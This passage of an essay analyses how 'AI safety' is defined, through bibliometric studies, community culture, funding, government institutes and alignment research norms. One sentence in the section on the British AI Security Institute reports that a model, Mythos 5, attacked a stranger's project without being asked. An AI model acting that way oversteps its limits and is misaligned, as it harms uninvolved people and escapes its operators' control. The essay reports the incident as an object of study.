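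The choice of databases matters even more, because it excludes most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people worried about superintelligence publish much of their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this. Their review is good evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it cannot show what share of all safety research that is, because the sample leaves out these sources.

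Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves later described the field differently after studying a different sample. For their 2026 comparison of safety and ethics papers, they enlarged the collection to 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and extended it to July 2025. This time they described AI safety as primarily anticipatory, concerned with the risks of growing capabilities. Both the sources and the dates had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

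### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at people instead of topics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were about neither subject, leaving 6,442. They classified the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed.

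One co-authorship study linked any two researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. It found that 83.1 percent of these links join two people from the same camp. The study describes the divide as structural and attributes it more to separate institutions than to separate ideas.

But by the same labels, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in this network are mixed, meaning that they have published on both subjects. The two figures are hard to reconcile until one looks at how the 83.1 percent breaks down. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links stay within safety, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within ethics. For every link that crosses the divide, there are therefore 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share of links that stay within a camp is then

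(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1 percent,

which is exactly the published total. The calculation has no place for links to mixed authors as a separate group. Either Roytburg and Miller left those authors out or they assigned each one to the nearer camp.

The second explanation is more likely. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one subject. But an author with only safety keywords and an author with only ethics keywords cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would count for both of them. The collaborations between the two groups must therefore involve authors who have both kinds of keywords but whom the calculation assigned to one group. This makes the groups look more separate than they are, since half of the regular authors work on both subjects.

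Authors do specialise to some extent. If an author's two papers were drawn at random from the collection, the author would have about a 59 percent chance of being mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the chance would be higher with more papers. The actual figure is slightly lower, at 51 percent.

The labels also cause some confusion. "Testing" and "explainability" are on the safety list, and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on testing hiring software for racial bias can count as mixed just because it contains the word "testing". In a check on 225 papers, the keywords alone had a false positive rate of 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but each remaining paper's camp still depended on its keywords.

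The other headline result is weaker than it looks. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps. But the results table counts authors, not papers, and shows that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random as a check, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few people with very many co-authors connect the whole network, regardless of how its members are labeled.

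Their best evidence for a real divide is that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is even lower, at 15.0 percent, which suggests that AI ethics is itself a loose collection of groups.

Both studies rely mainly on peer-reviewed work, which leaves out critics as well as forum writers. In the discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), two editors of a special issue of the journal *First Monday* explain that they put it together because papers on power in the AI industry were having trouble getting published. Earlier reviewers had told some of the contributors, in effect, not to name power.

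### The community around the forums

In that issue, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how a community that the 2025 review left out forms and spreads its ideas. In 2022, Ahmed was struck by how much money was reaching a small, close-knit group through the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. She explains in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team started from that fund to find out who worked on AI safety. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics.

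Ahmed and her colleagues studied four activities that they argue reinforce each other: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, join a campus group, choose a job at an AI company on the advice of people in the movement, and follow research on its forums. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations bring the movement's ideas with them. These ideas come largely from longtermism and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

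When FTX went bankrupt, Ahmed wondered whether the community would survive, but it grew. She told Hendrix that some professors had treated money from the Future Fund as an ordinary grant without asking what its donors wanted to achieve. She also said she had seen forum users advise each other to play down links to effective altruism, though she did not say how many such posts there were. She favours the kind of disclosure expected when the tobacco industry pays for research, which would be useful even if such posts were rare.

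The result again depends on the method, because a team that starts from a fund set up by an effective altruist will find effective altruists, just as a search for "robust" finds papers on noise. Ahmed's study is convincing as an account of one community that calls itself AI safety. She acknowledges in the Overthink interview that people worked on bias and wrongful arrests before that community existed. Émile Torres goes further in the discussion with Hendrix and says that the field of AI safety emerged directly from transhumanism and related movements. That is roughly true of the Singularity Institute, but not of Rushby, who in 1988 was working out how to limit the damage from expert systems.

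In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. That is a large share for a small community. She worries that readers will take these people's views for the consensus.

People in the community have practical reasons for some of the habits that trouble outsiders. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to recruit people he already knew for a new team than to vet strangers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has heard less flattering reasons. Some researchers told him that everyone they wanted to talk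 to already worked with them, or that they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper.

Speed has drawbacks, however. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering known methods because they do not engage with the conferences where those methods appeared. The Alignment Forum also restricts its membership. Researchers have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough.

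### Money, size and meeting places

Funders also define what counts as part of the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. A project on welfare fraud software would not obviously qualify for money in that category. The Future of Life Institute's first grants, in 2015, came to about $7 million. The two programmes differ in scope, so the thirtyfold difference is only a rough sign of growth, and it leaves out spending by companies and governments.

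Interest in entering the field has grown just as fast. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Application numbers don't measure how many people find work in the field.

The field's share of published papers depends on how the field is defined. Papers with only safety keywords make up 2.8 percent of the conference papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection. The wide definition is closer to the set of all papers on safety or ethics, which make up 6.3 percent.

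Unlike AI ethics, AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to assemble their safety papers from many sources. Workshops have filled part of the gap. WAISE, which adopted Yampolskiy's name for the field in 2018, meets alongside SAFECOMP, a long-established conference on computer safety, and so attracts engineers who certify trains and cars. SafeAI began a year later and met alongside a general AI conference. Roytburg and Miller observe that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI puts safety and ethics in separate tracks in its call for papers.

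The same few people often move between these organisations. Transformer gives the example of Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list of accidents. He worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR later grew, and now heads safety at the American government's AI testing centre. Such careers are almost unavoidable in a small field, but they make it harder to find reviewers who have no connection with the work.

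### From safety to security

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

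In 2024 the American institute described its purpose as advancing the "understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", a phrase that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote as an example of the wide definition. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's tasks are to develop voluntary standards with companies, test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, assess AI systems from rival countries, and resist foreign rules that the government considers a burden on American companies.

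None of the three definitions fits these remits. Fraud is not a catastrophe for humanity, and bias is plainly a harm. Most of the dangers that remain on the British list involve a hostile person or state, which is how security specialists usually think about danger. But the British institute has also studied danger without a hostile actor. In 2026 it investigated Mythos 5, a model that had attacked a stranger's project without being asked to, and this is alignment research.

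The AI Security Institute's exclusion of bias probably matters more than its new name. The National Physical Laboratory, not the institute, tested the British police's face recognition program, and nobody told the data regulator about the bias. Dividing the work between agencies is reasonable if they share their findings, which did not happen here. It is hard to say whether one institute with a wider remit would have reported the bias sooner.

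### A border drawn by evidence

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, instead treats alignment as a core part of AI safety in the wide sense, one that has to hold even in the worst case. Alignment research differs from most AI research in the evidence it needs. Most AI researchers show what a system can do and report how well it does on average, while alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something. A success rate of 99.9 percent is not enough if the remaining 0.1 percent includes an irreversible catastrophe.

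AI safety problems can be divided by whether researchers can observe enough failures to count them. This division helps researchers choose their methods more clearly than one based on the size of the harm or the researcher's background. In face recognition, for example, a researcher can run 10,000 searches and count the false matches. Researchers who worry that a system might seize control cannot wait for a sample of such events, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and deliberate attempts to provoke a failure.

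Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so by this standard an engineer who certifies flight controls also has more in common with alignment researchers than someone who removes insults from a chatbot does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to combine their "ethics" and "safety" teams. That makes sense for shared problems, such as finding out why a model gave a certain answer, but less sense where one team has to estimate how often a common error occurs and the other has to rule out a rare one.

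Alignment researchers do not yet seem to meet the standard meant to distinguish them. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of careful practice. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks and four reported worst-case results, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie plans to repeat the exercise with at least 30 papers and a second judge.
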